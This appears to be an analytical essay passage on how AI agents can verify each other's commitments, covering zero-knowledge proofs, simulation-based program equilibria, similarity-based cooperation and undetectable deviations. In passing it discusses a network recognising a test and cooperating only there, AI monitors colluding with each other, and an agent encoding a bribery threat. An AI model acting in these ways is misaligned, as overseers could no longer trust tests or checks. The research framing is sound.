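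DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem is a folk theorem, which describes the outcomes that agents can sustain in equilibrium. It gives sufficient conditions for agents to reach, without a mediator, outcomes that are efficient even after everyone's private information has come out. They also show how programs could carry out such a scheme. These programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player, given what it knows, expects to gain more than a small amount ε by switching programs.

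The scheme protects the second agent only if that agent's device can read the first agent's commitment and rely on it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or their models' source code, which may be impractical. The second agent must now verify too, and the difficulty depends on what the first agent promises. "I will charge 4 whatever I learn" is easy to check because it concerns a single action. A promise like "I will never use your security flaw" is harder, since it covers everything the first agent might do, including through copies of itself that the second agent has never seen.

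### Proving a property of a program nobody sees

Canetti and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to let someone commit to rules and follow them without ever disclosing them. For a seller with a hidden price, the method works roughly as follows.

1. The seller sends the buyer a string of numbers that fixes the price without revealing it, and proves that the hidden rules have whatever properties the buyer wants to check.
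2. The buyer decides whether to take part and states the most it would pay.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the rules fixed in the first step.

Suppose the hidden price is 70. A buyer who offers 60 learns only that the price is above 60. A buyer who offers 80 gets the product for 70 and can confirm that the seller didn't raise the price after hearing the offer.

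Canetti and colleagues define secrecy with a guessing game. Someone commits to two different sets of rules in random order, and a reader tries to tell which is which. Unless the reader has an enormous amount of computing power, it guesses correctly with probability at most ½ + ε, where ε can be very small. A seller who announces a false outcome fails the check with probability at least 1 − ε. Both guarantees assume that certain well-studied problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard, and a superintelligence might prove that assumption wrong. The honest parties need far less computing power than someone would need to cheat.

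The second data-centre agent could use this method to prove that its hidden program will open the disks. But it would still need an ordinary proof for the method to conceal. If its program is a network about which it can prove nothing, cryptography won't help, and it has to rewrite at least part of itself. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore reduce what the agent loses by exposing its code, but they don't reduce the work of rewriting it, and may add to it because such proofs are slow for large models.

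The method also protects only the seller's secrets, because the buyer has to state what it would pay. The buyer can tell if the seller breaks its promise by announcing the wrong outcome, but the method doesn't prevent this. Something else has to punish the seller or deliver the product.

### An arena that announces only the verdict

In the forum exchange about legible delegates, the proposer responded to the worry that sharing source code creates a security risk. The proposer said that the principals never need to see one another's delegates, because the delegates could negotiate inside an arena that reveals only the verdict. This hides both sides' secrets.

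However, someone has to run the arena. Canetti and colleagues retell how the poet Goethe tried to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his works. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher to make an offer. This should have encouraged an honest offer, since a publisher who offered more than the minimum would pay only the minimum. But the lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that, and Goethe did not learn how much the publisher would have been willing to pay.

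Two agents could avoid relying on a lawyer by building the arena together while both watch. Each would then have to understand the arena's program, which could be short and wouldn't contain either side's secrets. But the critic's objection to delegates still applies, because the arena can't make the principals obey the verdict.

The verdict also reveals information. Suppose the delegates bargain over a price that can take any of 1,000 values, and the arena announces only whether they agreed. If an agent could send in a new delegate each night and its opponent's limit stayed the same, it could halve the range each time and find the limit in about ten nights. The data-centre agents deal only once, so their single verdict reveals much less.

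### Running the other program instead of reading it

All of these methods need someone to establish what the counterpart's code will do. Another approach is simply to run it. As Howard noticed, two programs that do this to each other never finish. Oesterheld's 2019 paper on robust program equilibrium solved the problem with a program called ε-GroundedFairBot. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a version in which ε is 1%:

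- With probability 1%, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent.
- Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies whatever the opponent does.

When two copies meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But at each level, the program has a 1% chance of cooperating at once instead of running another simulation. There are 99 nested simulations on average, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The innermost program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the first program. Two copies therefore always cooperate, although each does so unconditionally only 1% of the time. If the programs instead had a 1% chance of defecting at once, two copies would always defect.

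The copies are also in equilibrium. A player that switches to a program that always defects gets 5 in the 1% of cases where the other program cooperates without checking, and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld said it was unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time. One answer is to defect about as often as the opponent does, as this program does. The opponent then averages 2.95, slightly less than it would get by always cooperating. In the disk-sharing game, even occasional defection lowers the opponent's average as long as ε is at most one third.

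Simulation offers the best argument that the verifier can do without a rewrite. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network, whereas a simulating program only has to run it. The simulating program also responds the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, however their code is written.

The program loses a little to defectors because it cooperates with them 1% of the time. In the disk-sharing game, it gets 0.99 on average against a defector instead of 1. If the payoff for being betrayed were −97, it would average only 0.02. Setting ε to 0.01% would raise this to 0.99, but two copies would then need 9,999 nested simulations on average, and if the programs contain large networks, each simulation would require running one.

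Simulation doesn't reduce exposure either, because the first data-centre agent needs a complete working copy of the second to simulate it. The first agent could then offer the copy one price after another to find the most the second would pay, without understanding any of its code. The two agents could prevent this by running their simulations inside an arena.

### Three or more players

Oesterheld's original program doesn't extend easily to larger groups. If each of three programs simulates both of the others 99% of the time, each simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers.

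1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count is its time step.
2. If the count is zero, the program moves at once.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs at earlier time steps, by giving them the list with some numbers removed from the front.
4. It then chooses its move in response to what they did.

Every simulation is at an earlier step than the program that started it, so the chain of simulations has to end. The programs are in effect playing an imaginary repeated game, in which they can punish whichever program defected first. A simulated program can't tell how many steps come after its own, so it can't tell that it is a simulation. If the programs store results instead of repeating the same simulations, the average running time is finite.

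With shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit it to. Without them, the programs can't sustain some of these payoffs. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can share, try to grab more, or hire a lawyer to enforce an equal split. If all three share, each gets 10. But when each program has only its own random numbers, the other two can't coordinate their responses to a pirate who defects three quarters of the time, so the defector averages at least 10.66. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no simulation-based program can achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness, but left open exactly which outcomes remain possible.

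### When the option to simulate does harm

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three found simulation helps when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

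For example, suppose both data-centre agents already get 3 each. The second could attack the first's network, leaving the first with 0 and itself with 2. The first could also pay the second a bribe of 2, of which the second would receive 1 after fees. If the first agent can't examine the second's program, it ignores any threat, because an attack would hurt the second agent too. If the first agent can simulate the program, the second can submit one that attacks unless it receives the bribe. The first agent runs this program, sees that the threat is real, and pays. The first then gets 1 and the second gets 4, so their total falls from 6 to 5.

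A proof would make the same threat believable, so the threat gives the first agent a reason to avoid both reading and simulating the program, but no reason to prefer reading. If the second agent knew that nobody would run or read its program, it would gain nothing by writing the threat into it.

### Cooperating with whatever is similar

A verifier might also need only a single number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only a measure of how different the two programs are. A program can cooperate when the difference is small and defect when it is large, like a more tolerant CliqueBot. The paper proves that every outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. It also shows that machine-learning methods can find cooperative equilibria in games with more complicated choices.

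The method is attractive partly because it tends to produce equal outcomes. In a certain class of symmetric games, if the measure meets a few intuitive requirements, the only efficient equilibrium gives both players the same payoff.

Finding the right measure of similarity is difficult. The theorem lets the measure vary with the outcome it has to support, so it doesn't guarantee that a ready-made measure would work. Counting the characters that differ would be a poor choice, because changing one word can turn a program that opens its disks into one that keeps them shut. The measure has to register any change that affects the deal. Calculating it also requires access to both programs. If the two companies built their agents separately, the agents may have little in common to measure.

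### The least a counterpart can reveal

Duclaux and colleagues proved a minimum for how much of the code all these methods must show. Suppose the first data-centre agent can see only how the second's program responds to 1,000 test requests. The second agent can replace its program with one that gives the same 1,000 responses but keeps its disks shut tonight. The first agent sees no difference, so it still opens its disks, and the second gets 5 instead of 3.

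Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation. If both players can always change their program's move without changing what the other observes, programs that don't randomise can sustain only the equilibria of the ordinary game, in which nobody reads code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. So how much a counterpart reveals matters less than whether the information would change if it cheated. A one-line proof that the disks will open is more useful than a billion facts about the counterpart's network that would stay the same if it decided to cheat, because a counterpart that was going to cheat could not produce the proof.

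The same result explains why simulation fails if the second agent's network can recognise that it is running in a test: it can cooperate in the test and defect when the disks are real. The first agent therefore has to simulate the actual situation closely enough that the network can't tell the difference.

Critch and colleagues argued that agents may often know enough about each other already. In a one-shot game, players can reach a Nash equilibrium only if each correctly predicts what the other will do, and they need some source for that prediction, perhaps conversation or past behaviour. Critch and colleagues suggested that agents could often use the same source to learn about each other's conditional commitments. This is persuasive for a game like choosing a meeting time, but weaker for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can see that defecting is better without knowing anything about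 its opponent.

### Cooperation when programs know only part of the truth

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much partial information is enough. They used the same eight programs as in their study of full transparency, but gave each program the probability that its opponent was each of the eight, instead of the opponent's code.

They generated these probabilities in two ways. One kind of signal made it hard to tell apart programs that behave alike, judged by how often their moves differed against other opponents. The other did the same for programs whose code looks alike. Duclaux and colleagues then varied two settings:

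- Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. It ran from 0, where the signal is useless, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly, in steps of 0.01.
- Caution is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates if it is at least 80% sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. The study used nine levels from 0 to 1.

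For each combination, the researchers found all the equilibria and simulated populations as before. The results changed abruptly. With signals based on behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

More cautious programs needed more information. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 with signals based on behaviour and 0.07 with signals based on code. At a caution of 1, full cooperation required complete transparency with either kind of signal. Below the threshold, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, although in three narrow ranges of low transparency they cycled without settling. When the researchers reversed their assumption about the pairings whose outcomes nobody has proved, high transparency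 still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

These results suggest that agents can cooperate without reading all of each other's code if they accept some risk. A program that cooperates when it is 80% sure lacks DupocBot's guarantee and can lose to a defector. The verifier in the earlier example, which got −97 when betrayed, needed to be more than 98% sure, so it would probably need nearly complete information.

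These numbers probably mean little outside this experiment. It used only eight programs, both sides knew them all, and the probabilities never had to cover an unforeseen one. A real counterpart could write a new program designed to give the same signal as a cooperative one. That would be easiest with signals based on how code looks, so the threshold of 0.07 is especially hard to rely on. Duclaux and colleagues describe the eight as toy programs, far from large neural networks. They were also interested in preventing cooperation, because AI systems assigned to check one another would be colluding if they cooperated.

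### What the verifier still has to know

All of these methods require the verifier to know something about its counterpart, including that the program in question is the one that will act. They differ in what else the verifier needs and in whether the counterpart has to change.

| Method | What else the verifier has to know | Does the counterpart have to rewrite anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the network's numbers | That the proof holds whatever the numbers are | Yes, the part that carries out the deal |
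| Conditional disclosure | What the code will do once it has seen it | Yes, if the code is opaque |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Which property to ask for | Yes, enough to have a proof |
| Verdict-only arena | That the arena is honest and the other principal will obey the verdict | No, but it has to build a delegate |
| Simulation | The situation to simulate, and that the counterpart can't recognise a simulation | No |
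| Similarity | That the measure would register any change that matters to the deal | No, if the two programs are already alike |

Simulation is the most promising way to avoid a rewrite when the agents are strangers. It suits a deal that depends on one decision, if the verifier can reproduce the circumstances and accept a small chance of losing to a defector. If the second data-centre agent's network stays in control of the disks all night, the first agent can't list all the situations it would need to simulate. The first agent would do better to demand a short program that takes the disks out of the network's control.
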